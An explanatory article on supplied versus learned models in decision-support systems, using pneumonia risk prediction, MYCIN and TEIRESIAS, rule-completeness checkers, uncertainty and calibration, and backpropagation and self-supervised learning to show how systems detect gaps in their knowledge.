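# Models that machines learn, models that people supply, and systems that detect gaps in their own knowledge

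## What is the difference between a model people supply and one a system builds for itself?

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person make decisions, such as whom to admit to hospital, which loan to grant or which machine part to replace. To do this it needs a model, which is a description of its subject that it can use to work out answers. If people write the description, as rules, categories, features or equations, it is a supplied model. If the program forms the description from data or experience, within an architecture and a training goal that people have chosen, the model is self-generated. Both kinds of model will be incomplete. Since the rule-based medical programs of the 1970s, researchers have worked on programs that could detect gaps in their models and then decline to answer, ask a question or pass the case to a person.

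The running example is a tool that estimates how likely a patient with pneumonia is to die. Doctors want the estimate early so they can decide whom to admit. High-risk patients need a hospital bed, but low-risk patients are often safer at home because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

An information model lists the entities, attributes and relations that such an aid can represent, such as patients, their ages, and the relation between a patient and a drug. Somebody has to settle this list before the aid can assess anyone. A representation is the internal numbers or symbols that the program computes from its input about one patient before it produces an answer. A feature is one property of the input that the representation records. For example, age is an attribute in the information model, and "65 or older: yes" is a feature of Mrs Smith's representation. Parameters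 are the adjustable numbers in the program that govern how features turn into an answer. During training, the program computes answers for past cases, compares them with what happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

### Four steps from written rules to learned change

Step one is the hand-written rule, such as CURB-65, the simplest pneumonia aid. It gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/l, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026) reports that CURB-65 and the longer Pneumonia Severity Index are still the most widely used ways of predicting how a case will end. People chose the five features and the cut-offs, and gave every feature a weight of one. They ran regressions on patient records to see which features were associated with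 death, but they left out blood albumin, a strong predictor, because many hospitals cannot get the test done at night.

At step two, people still choose the features, and training sets the weights. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. Each record has 46 features, such as age, asthma and chest X-ray findings. The model starts from a baseline score, adds a contribution for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and converts the total s into a probability of death with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises the risk from 10% to about 23%.

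A small comparison from the same work shows how much a model can gain from its weights alone. For an earlier study, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ten bands for age. Caruana and colleagues trained their model once on those bands and once on the raw numbers, letting the program fit its own curve for each measurement. Using the experts' bands lowered AUC by about 0.01. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) The full model reached 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, the standard method, which used the experts' bands. These gains are modest, and people supplied the list of 46 features throughout.

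In step three, the program also learns the features. It receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and nobody has to tell it what to look for. A convolutional neural network passes the image through a series of layers. According to Zhu and colleagues, the early layers may respond to edges and textures, and the deeper ones to more intricate patterns such as the shape of a lung abnormality. In 2023 Kim and colleagues built a network of this type that predicts death within 30 days from a patient's first chest X-ray. Imaging Technology News reported that the 7,105 patients in its development data all came from one institution. The network reached an AUC of 0.83 and did better than CURB-65 on a test set from a later period.

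All these aids turn a patient at one moment into one number. *EHRWorld* (2026), a paper on simulating patients from their records, criticizes an earlier generation of neural networks on similar grounds, calling them "passive observers" because they predict an outcome from a fixed history and do not model how the patient changes under treatment. A world model does model these changes. It takes a state and an action and produces the next state, and it can run a case forward by repeating this. People can write a world model by hand, as they did with the rule-based patient simulator Synthea, but at step four the system learns it from data. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a simulator that was trained on more than 200 million clinical records and writes a patient's future one coded entry at a time. Delphi-2M, which *Medical world models in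 healthcare* (2026) reviews, covers the course of more than 1,000 diseases.

A smaller system shows the workings better. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, divide a hospital stay into six-hour windows. For each window an encoder, which is a small neural network, turns vital signs, laboratory values and demographic data into a state z of 128 numbers. A list of yes-or-no entries, a, records which drugs the patient received. The model then predicts

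next z = z + F(z, a) × (z − previous z).

The model predicts the patient's next state by transforming the latest change in state with a matrix F, which depends on the present state and the drugs, and adding the result to the present state. Training pushes the 128 predicted numbers towards the 128 that the encoder computes from what actually happened. With that goal alone, the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every patient the same numbers, so the designers added a term that forces the states to spread out. When they removed it, training collapsed.

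Nobody told this system what the 128 numbers should mean or how sepsis unfolds, but people chose the hospital database, the six-hour window, the five classes of drugs, the number 128, the form of the equation and the training goal. They also limited the input to the most frequent variables, which excludes rare tests, even informative ones. The form of the equation, which people fixed before training, also left a gap in the self-generated model. The equation multiplies the latest change, so when a patient is stable and that change is close to zero, no drug can move the predicted state much. Lee and colleagues list this among their limitations.

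### Three kinds of gap

A knowledge gap is something a system needs to answer correctly but lacks. The term covers quite different situations, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a fact about the patient is missing, perhaps because nobody measured the urea or the result is still in the laboratory. Someone can get it, provided the system can tell that it is missing. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means "not measured or assumed normal". The data contain no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, so the model's curve over the whole normal range is not based on any data. Lee and colleagues avoid this confusion by storing two numbers for each measurement, the value and a marker for whether anyone took the measurement.

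In other cases, every fact is on the card, but the system lacks knowledge about patients of this kind. The studies behind CURB-65 excluded people with cancer. Among the patients they included, fewer than 2% of those who scored 0 or 1 died. *Predicting pneumonia mortality using CURB-65, PSI, and patient characteristics* reports that at a comprehensive cancer centre, 24 of the 165 patients who scored 0 or 1 (14.6%) died within 28 days. This was a single centre, and some of those patients may have died of the cancer rather than the pneumonia. Still, a low score clearly did not indicate the same low risk there as in the original hospitals. The remedy here is data on more such patients.

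A missing concept is harder to see. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared several learning methods on pneumonia records, and one that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, but the pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. Two decades later, a model built by Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern. None of the 46 features in their data records how quickly or aggressively doctors treated a patient. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that a model retrained with such a feature would likely show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

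Adding more patients with the same 46 features would only have reinforced the false lesson. Testing the model on patients held back from training, the usual check, would not have helped either, because those patients had received the same care. The error would have come to light when a hospital used the aid to send asthmatics home. Learned world models have the same problem. *Medical world models* (2026) observes that the future contained in a health record "is not purely biological", and Lee and colleagues warn readers not to read their simulations of treatments as estimates of what a treatment causes.

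### Chance, ignorance and calibration

Machine learning researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty (for an introduction, see Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the outcome, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) ties aleatoric uncertainty to the question of what a random draw from a distribution will be, and epistemic uncertainty to the question of which distribution is relevant. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients like Mrs Smith die. Uncertainty about whether she will die is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the right figure for a patient with her rare cancer is 10 in 100 or 30 in 100 is epistemic, and the records of a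 few hundred similar patients would do much to settle it.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by statisticians, argues that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge. If two patients have identical entries for all 46 features and only one dies, the difference is chance for a model confined to those features. But bacterial pneumonia is deadlier than viral, and a laboratory result that distinguished the two would make part of that difference knowable.

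*Machine Learning* (2025), which compares the field's usage with that of physicists, notes that epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. This definition fits the cancer patients well, because the data included few of them, so the parameters that concern them stay uncertain. It fits the missing concept in the asthma case badly. The data included plenty of asthmatics and showed a consistent pattern, so a system could have had little uncertainty about its parameters and still been wrong about what to do.

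If a system states how confident it is, people can at least check whether it is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If the pneumonia aid is calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk of death will die. If 25 die, its risk estimates are too low, even if it ranks the patients well by risk.

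Calibration is desirable, but a useless system can also be well calibrated. Caruana and colleagues built their model so that anyone can remove a feature's contribution without biasing the rest. If every contribution is removed, only the baseline remains, and every patient gets the average risk of 10.86%. This is perfectly calibrated on the 14,199 patients, because 1,542 of them died. But a healthy 25-year-old gets the same number as a confused 90-year-old with a high fever. The AUC is 0.5, and the model can't help a doctor with one free bed decide who should get it.

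Conversely, the X-ray network of Kim and colleagues ranked patients well, but according to Zhu and colleagues, its predicted risks did not match the death rates in test sets from outside hospitals. Zhu and colleagues also found that few studies of pneumonia aids report calibration clearly. An aid needs both to tell patients apart and to estimate their risks accurately, and a good score on one is no evidence of the other.

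### A model with no list of contents

A doctor who has never seen CURB-65 can read it in a minute and object that it omits cancer. A neural network consists of parameters, millions of them even in Lee and colleagues' small model, and none is labelled "asthma" or "cancer", so a doctor can't read it in the same way.

The 1990s project had this problem. Its neural networks were the most accurate models, on one data set by a wide margin, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using them on patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they had learned of the asthma pattern from a different, readable model and had no way to find out what else the networks had picked up. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive care, and a network would then advise sending them home. The researchers chose logistic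 regression instead, because anyone can find the weight for asthma in it and change it.

Their worry looks reasonable in hindsight. Caruana and colleagues' readable model showed two more suspicious patterns in the old data: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed that the original network had also learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rule about them. His belief is unconfirmed but plausible, because both models learned from the same kind of records.

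A readable list shows what a model contains, but readers must already know what should be there to notice errors or gaps. The asthma rule looked wrong only because doctors already knew better, and a false pattern about a condition nobody understood would have gone unnoticed. With a learned model, even a knowledgeable reader has no list to check, so the system itself has to do part of the search for gaps. This connects the study of learned models to the study of systems that detect gaps in their own knowledge.

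## Could the rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s find gaps in their own knowledge?

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Researchers at Stanford University began work on it in 1972. Its medical knowledge was a supplied model of about 450 if-then rules, plus some 1,000 facts in tables. Anyone could print and read the rules, but a printout doesn't show which rules are missing. Over the next decade, several groups wrote programs to help find the missing ones.

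### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Clancey (1981) examines one rule at length in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. Rule 543 applies if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It concludes that there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

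MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. To identify the organism, it looked up every rule that draws a conclusion about the organism's identity. One of these, rule 543, depends on whether the patient takes steroids, so that became the next goal. Under another rule, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids, and under a third, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences) is not immunosuppressed. MYCIN then asked the doctor whether the patient was a compromised host. If the doctor typed "no", MYCIN concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed and had not received steroids, so rule 543 did not apply. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

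The numbers in the rule are certainty factors. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's own retrospective, explains that the team asked specialists how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew that the premises were true. In terms of probability, a certainty factor for positive evidence is roughly

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the evidence e, and P(h|e) is the probability afterwards. This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the evidence raises the probability of an organism from 10% to 37%, it removes 27 of 90 points of doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.3.

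Suppose one rule supports an organism at 0.3 and another at 0.8. The first rule leaves 0.7 of the doubt and the second removes 0.8 of that, so the combined certainty is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86. MYCIN disregarded anything at or below 0.2, mainly to avoid pointless questions. Two rules at 0.1 combine to only 0.19, which was too little to put an organism on the list.

This arithmetic soon attracted criticism. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) shows that a substantial part of the scheme is equivalent to ordinary probability theory with an added assumption of statistical independence. The definition above gives 0.86 if the two findings occur independently, both among all patients and among patients without the infection. But two signs of the same infection tend to occur together, because the patients who have it show both. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty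 Factors* (1985) shows that the definition is also inconsistent with the formulas that MYCIN used to combine the numbers. If we assume only that the findings are independent within the infected group and within the uninfected group, the definition gives 0.96 when the infection's initial probability is 10% and 0.89 when it is 50%, while MYCIN's calculation gives 0.86 in both cases.

The critics' point about modularity matters more for finding gaps. The MYCIN team wanted experts to be able to add or remove any rule without touching the rest. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, argue that rules about uncertain matters are rarely separate in meaning, even when they are written separately. Twenty overlapping rules with certainty factors of 0.2 each combine to give 0.99, even if they all rest on much the same evidence. Someone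 who fills a gap with a new rule therefore has to check related rules too. *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016) traces the model's flaws to this assumption of modularity, and finds that in some circumstances the model assumes more independence than the simple Bayesian programs it was meant to improve on.

The team largely conceded the theoretical point. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the team's attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory "flawed" and describes the factors as heuristics. It also reports that the advice did not depend on their precise values, and that experts needed only four or five degrees of strength. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the original MYCIN for his doctorate, later favoured a different method. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommend networks that state which variables depend on which and attach probabilities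 to those links.

### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN gave good advice despite its faulty arithmetic. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues had a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods choose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

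The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, whereas the student failed in three cases. But MYCIN scored only slightly higher than the best specialist, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 compared with 50. A rater's objection also did not always mean that a prescription was wrong. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the raters had done, and the other four marked it down because they had added a second drug.

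Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. All ten were also cases of meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered in detail. The study measured the quality of the program's advice on those cases but did not test whether it would detect a case that its rules did not cover. A prank by the computer scientist John McCarthy suggests that it often would not. He told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and MYCIN accepted the answer.

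### Tracing a wrong answer to a missing rule

Randall Davis, a member of the MYCIN group, built a program called TEIRESIAS to help experts correct and extend the rules. His paper *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) includes a session from December 1975 that shows how it worked.

MYCIN has diagnosed a bacterial infection of the blood and named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert types that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two others, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS has recorded every rule that MYCIN tried, and it starts with *Pseudomonas*.

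TEIRESIAS displays rule 184, which had put *Pseudomonas* on the list with a certainty of 0.3. The rule applies to rod-shaped bacteria with certain laboratory properties if "the category of the organism is not known". The expert answers that the rule is correct but should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have been able to deduce that the category was Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. TEIRESIAS then shows the two rules that could have established that category and marks the condition on which each had failed. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and should have failed here. That leaves a missing rule as the only explanation, so TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one that would establish the category as Enterobacteriaceae in this patient.

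The error arose because Rule 184 treats an unknown category as a reason to consider *Pseudomonas*, and MYCIN could not distinguish a category that the evidence left open from one that it lacked a rule to work out. A missing rule therefore counted as evidence for the wrong organism.

The expert types rule 383 in English, stating that if the infection is primary bacteremia and the culture site is normally sterile, there is evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS translates the rule by matching keywords and at first turns his two conditions into four. After he corrects the translation, the program prints a message that most rules about an organism's category that mention the culture site and the infection also mention the portal of entry, the route by which the organism got into the body. It offers to write the extra condition, and the expert accepts. It fills in "GI", for the gastrointestinal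 tract, because that was the answer for this patient earlier in the consultation. Davis notes that this is only a plausible guess, since the right condition may be broader. The program also prints that such rules usually draw a conclusion about the organism's identity as well, but the expert declines to add one.

TEIRESIAS then reruns the case, and the one new rule corrects all three errors. Because the category is now established, rule 184 no longer applies and *Pseudomonas* disappears from the results. Another rule that required the category now adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

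### A model of the rules

TEIRESIAS based its objection on a rule model, a short description of what rules on one topic usually look like. Each rule model has four parts:

- a list of the rules that it summarizes;
- a description of a typical rule, covering its conditions and its conclusions;
- pointers to models of broader groups of rules;
- pointers to models of narrower groups.

The description records which attributes usually appear in the rules and which tend to appear together. TEIRESIAS produced it simply by keeping the attributes and combinations whose score across the group was high enough. The model for rules that establish a category included the gram stain (a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by how they take up a dye), with a strength of 3.83, and the combination of culture site, infection and portal of entry, with a strength of 1.23. Rule 383 included the culture site and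 infection but not the portal of entry, which triggered the objection.

TEIRESIAS assembled these descriptions automatically from the current rule base and recomputed the relevant ones whenever a rule changed. The medical rules were a model that people supplied, but TEIRESIAS generated the rule models itself, and they described the system's own knowledge. Davis describes a program with both as one that, in a primitive sense, "knows what it knows".

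The objection rested on little evidence. The model for categories summarized only six rules, so the "most rules" that mention site and infection were at most a handful. TEIRESIAS used this model because it had no narrower one for Enterobacteriaceae. Davis admits that the program could not distinguish accidental patterns from real ones, and that if the existing rules were wrong or unrepresentative, it might "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

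TEIRESIAS could also propose where to add rules. When an expert asked, it went through its rule models from weakest to strongest, judging strength by the number of rules and their certainty factors. In the printed example, it reports that only two rules identify enterococcus and asks for another. But two rules might be enough for one organism, while a hundred might be too few for another. Davis recognized that the program needed a measure of how much there was to know, and he saw no easy way to get one from the rule base alone. Requiring at least one rule for every attribute would not work either, because no rule could deduce a patient's name.

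The session also makes the task look easier than it usually was. Davis created the bug by deleting one rule, chosen to show many of the program's abilities, so exactly one rule was missing and the rest fitted around it. Davis also played the expert. The program did not detect the error. A person had to reject the diagnosis, identify the condition that should have failed, name the correct category and confirm that the existing rules were sound. TEIRESIAS narrowed the search from a whole rule base to one specific request, which is valuable because experts find it much easier to answer a specific question than to list everything they know.

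Its rule models could flag only departures from patterns already in the rules. If every existing rule about a topic left out the same important condition, the models would not flag its absence from a new rule.

### Listing the cases that no rule covers

Finding gaps through wrong diagnoses is slow and requires a program that already runs. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a checker that looks for gaps without needing a patient case or a wrong answer. They built it for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on chemotherapy.

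The checker groups together all rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. It collects every condition that these rules mention, lists every possible combination of values, and looks up which rules apply to each. In the published example, the rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan use three conditions. For two of them, the cycle number and the number of cycles since radiation, the only value that any rule names is 1, so the checker lumps all other values together. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

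| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after significant radiation? | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Rule 80 applies |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67 duplicate each other |
| No | Yes | No | Only the default rule applies |
| Yes | Yes | No | No rule |
| No | No | Yes | Rule 82 applies |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rules 600 and 69 conflict |
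| No | No | No | Only the default rule applies |
| Yes | No | No | No rule |

Both holes concern patients whose blood counts require a lower dose and who are not in their first cycle after radiation. The checker drafts a rule for each hole, with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert. Suwa and colleagues report that they found rules the oncology expert had overlooked by running the checker regularly, but they do not say how many.

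The checker sometimes reports a gap that is not real. It once proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. Only a person could tell that this was a false alarm, but the discussion that followed improved the rule base by showing that several yes-or-no entries were really different values of a single entry. The method also depends on small groups of rules, because 20 yes-or-no conditions would produce more than a million combinations.

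A full table can also be misleading. CURB-65 gives a score for all 32 combinations of its five yes-or-no features, so the checker would find nothing missing, even though cancer is not one of those features.

### An assumption that every symptom has a cause

In *MOLE* (1986), Eshelman and McDermott tried to give a program some expectations that did not come from its existing rules. MOLE, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, helped experts build diagnostic systems. It assumed that every abnormal finding has an explanation and that one should not accept two explanations when one is enough. A system with these assumptions can detect a finding that nothing in its model explains.

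In their example, a steel rolling mill is producing steel that is too narrow, and one of its rolls, the looper roll, is oscillating. MOLE diagnoses a worn-out roll, since this would explain both symptoms. The expert rejects this diagnosis and names another cause for the narrow steel. Nothing in the model now explains the oscillation, so MOLE asks what else could cause it. If the expert has no answer, MOLE asks how sure he is that the roll is oscillating. If he is certain, MOLE adds a "dummy" cause to the model, which in effect marks a gap that the expert can't yet fill.

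MOLE waited for a test case partly because of problems with its predecessor, MORE, which inspected the model without one and asked about anything that looked incomplete. For the rolling mill, MORE found 18 places where a distinguishing feature might be missing, and the expert could supply a feature for only one of them. For the others, he may have been unable to think of the feature, or there may have been none. An expert would soon lose patience with so many questions he could not answer. MOLE still inspected the model without a test case, but for fewer kinds of fault, such as two causes that no symptom could tell apart. Otherwise it asked for missing knowledge only after a wrong diagnosis that the knowledge could have changed. This made the questions more useful, but the program again depended on a person who already knew the right answer. If a wrong diagnosis explained every symptom, MOLE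 would have asked nothing until someone objected.

### Why writing the rules became the bottleneck

All these programs could help locate a gap, but an expert still had to fill it. People called the work of turning an expert's knowledge into rules "knowledge engineering", a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* attributes to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. By the time the MYCIN team wrote its retrospective, researchers saw this work as the "critical bottleneck" in building such systems.

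Part of the difficulty was that experts had often never put their knowledge into words. Most of them could not program, so a knowledge engineer had to learn enough medicine to question them and then code the answers. Building a knowledge base could take several person-years. As subjects grew more complex, experts seemed to have less time to give, and when experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them. Its best solution was to appoint one person as "czar" of the knowledge base. TEIRESIAS gave experts a way to refine the rules themselves, but *Major Lessons from This Work* describes attempts to reduce dependence on knowledge engineers as largely unsuccessful.

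The rules were also hard to maintain. Clancey reports that people other than their original authors found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify, because the rules left out the reasons behind them. In rule 543, for example, the condition about meningitis comes before the one about bacteria, so MYCIN settles those questions in that order, but the rule doesn't record the author's reason for it. Davis recalls experts astonished by old rules that seemed to make little sense, which is why TEIRESIAS required a written justification for every new rule.

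The MYCIN team stopped developing the infectious-disease rules in 1978, and the program never went into routine use. Its cost, long typed consultations and gaps in medical coverage all counted against it. The team had considered using a program to read medical articles, but preparing the articles seemed likely to take as much work as writing the rules. The team lacked the resources to try learning rules from cases, and Davis observed that for many subjects the necessary data did not yet exist. Where the data did exist, he thought a program that learned from examples might find knowledge that its builders did not have, which no interview with an expert could offer.

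## How does a learning system build its own representation?

A program that learns from examples can only discover something its builders did not know if it can form features they did not give it. Logistic regression, the method chosen for the 1990s pneumonia project, only weighs the features it is given. A neural network can form new ones, and a very small problem called exclusive-or illustrates how.

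### A problem that needs a new feature

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. It can't be computed by a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0 for (0, 0) only if t isn't negative, and it outputs 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if each weight exceeds t. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1). If the four inputs are plotted as points, they form a square with matching outputs on opposite corners, and no straight line separates the 1s from the 0s.

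A person who understands the problem can supply the missing feature, the product x1·x2. The sum x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 then equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs, as required. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in their 1986 book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network that connects its inputs directly to its output can solve the problem if it is given a third input of this kind.

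A network can also compute the features it needs in hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs. Two are enough:

- h1 = 1 if x1 + x2 > 0.5, so h1 computes OR;
- h2 = 1 if x1 + x2 > 1.5, so h2 computes AND;
- the output is 1 if h1 − h2 > 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | h1 (OR) | h2 (AND) | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
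| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden units give (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The four inputs therefore become three points, and a straight line can separate the shared point from the other two.

### Learning hidden units from errors alone

People can write down these weights because they already know about OR and AND. Training examples give only the right final answer, not what the hidden units should do. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a procedure that works out what each hidden unit should have done. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently found variants of it.

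The abrupt thresholds have to go first, because a small change in a weight usually leaves a 0-or-1 output unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to adjust it. Each unit instead uses the smooth curve that turned scores into risks in the pneumonia model, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). For one example with desired output d and actual output y, the error is ½(y − d)². Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the input forward through the network to get y.
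2. Compute the output's error signal, δ = (d − y) · y · (1 − y).
3. Pass it back to each hidden unit. A hidden unit with output h and a weight w to the output gets the signal h · (1 − h) · w · δ.
4. Change every weight by a small rate × the signal of the receiving unit × the output of the sending unit.

This is gradient descent, since each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

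Suppose the input is (1, 1), so the answer should be 0, but the network gives 0.6. One hidden unit produces 0.7 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −0.5. The output unit's error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight of −0.5 becomes about −0.55. The hidden unit's own signal is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.5) × (−0.144) ≈ 0.015, so its weights from both inputs rise by about 0.008. It now responds slightly more to (1, 1) and suppresses the output slightly more. When the input is (0, 1) or (1, 0) and the output is too low, the same calculation makes the hidden unit respond less. Over many repetitions, it can become an AND detector.

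The only hidden unit can also learn to come on when neither input is on, as it did in one solution that the chapter prints, which took 558 passes through the four inputs. The starting weights must be random, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical corrections and stay identical.

Following the slope downhill can also end in a dip that is not the lowest point. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and this happened only twice. The two networks that got stuck each had two hidden units and gave 0.5, the least informative answer possible, for two of the four inputs. Extra hidden units reduced the average number of presentations needed for learning from about 245 with two units to about 120 with 32.

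Their result on another task came close to what Davis had hoped for. The network had to decide whether a string of six 0s and 1s was symmetric about its middle, and it learned to do this with two hidden units. In each unit, the weights for mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric string gave a total of zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gave every possible half-string a different total, so only symmetric strings cancelled. The researchers had not thought of such an elegant solution.

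The 1986 letter uses a more realistic task. Two family trees, one English and one Italian, contain 24 people and 104 facts about relationships, such as who is whose aunt or father. Each person has a separate input unit, so the input contains nothing about age or nationality. After training on 100 of the facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the other four facts right, though four is a small test. Rumelhart and colleagues contrast this network with older perceptrons, which "do not learn representations" because people fixed their feature detectors by hand.

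### Goals that need no human labels

In all these tasks, people supplied the right answers. Doing that for millions of X-rays would take specialists years. In self-supervised learning, the designers hide part of the data and train the network to predict it from the rest, so the hidden part serves as the right answer.

Language models mostly learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

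L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)).

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. To keep the loss low, the representation must capture whatever in the earlier text changes the odds of what follows, including grammar, topic and many facts. It will pick up misleading patterns just as readily. For example, a model that predicts the next entry in old hospital records can lower its loss by encoding that asthmatics with pneumonia tend to survive.

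Masked prediction hides a set M of tokens anywhere in the sequence and uses what remains on both sides:

L = −Σ log p(x_i | all tokens outside M), summed over the hidden tokens i in M.

Predicting missing parts of the input forces the network to encode how each part depends on everything around it. For images, the network can predict the missing pixels, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. This loss also rewards the network for encoding fine texture that may not be useful.

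Contrastive learning avoids reconstructing anything. The designers make two altered versions, or views, of one image by cropping it or shifting its colours, and the network must pick out the matching view from a group that includes other images. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(z, z_j)/τ) ].

Here z and z⁺ are the representations of the two views, s measures how similar two representations are, τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count, and the sum runs over the matching view and all the others. The network has to encode features that distinguish one image from another and stay the same when the images are altered. Training does little to preserve anything that the alterations change. If the designers vary the colours at random, the representation may lose colour, which would be a serious gap in a tool for examining stained tissue.

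Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also hide part of the input, but they predict its representation instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, train a video model at Meta with the loss

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(E′(y))‖₁.

The encoder E turns a clip x with missing patches into numbers. The predictor P uses those numbers and the positions Δ of the missing patches to predict the output of E′, a slowly changing copy of the encoder, for the complete clip y. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the missing patches, and sg means that training does not adjust E′ through this loss. Because the network does not have to predict pixels, it can represent what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out the exact position of each blade of grass. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes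 this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

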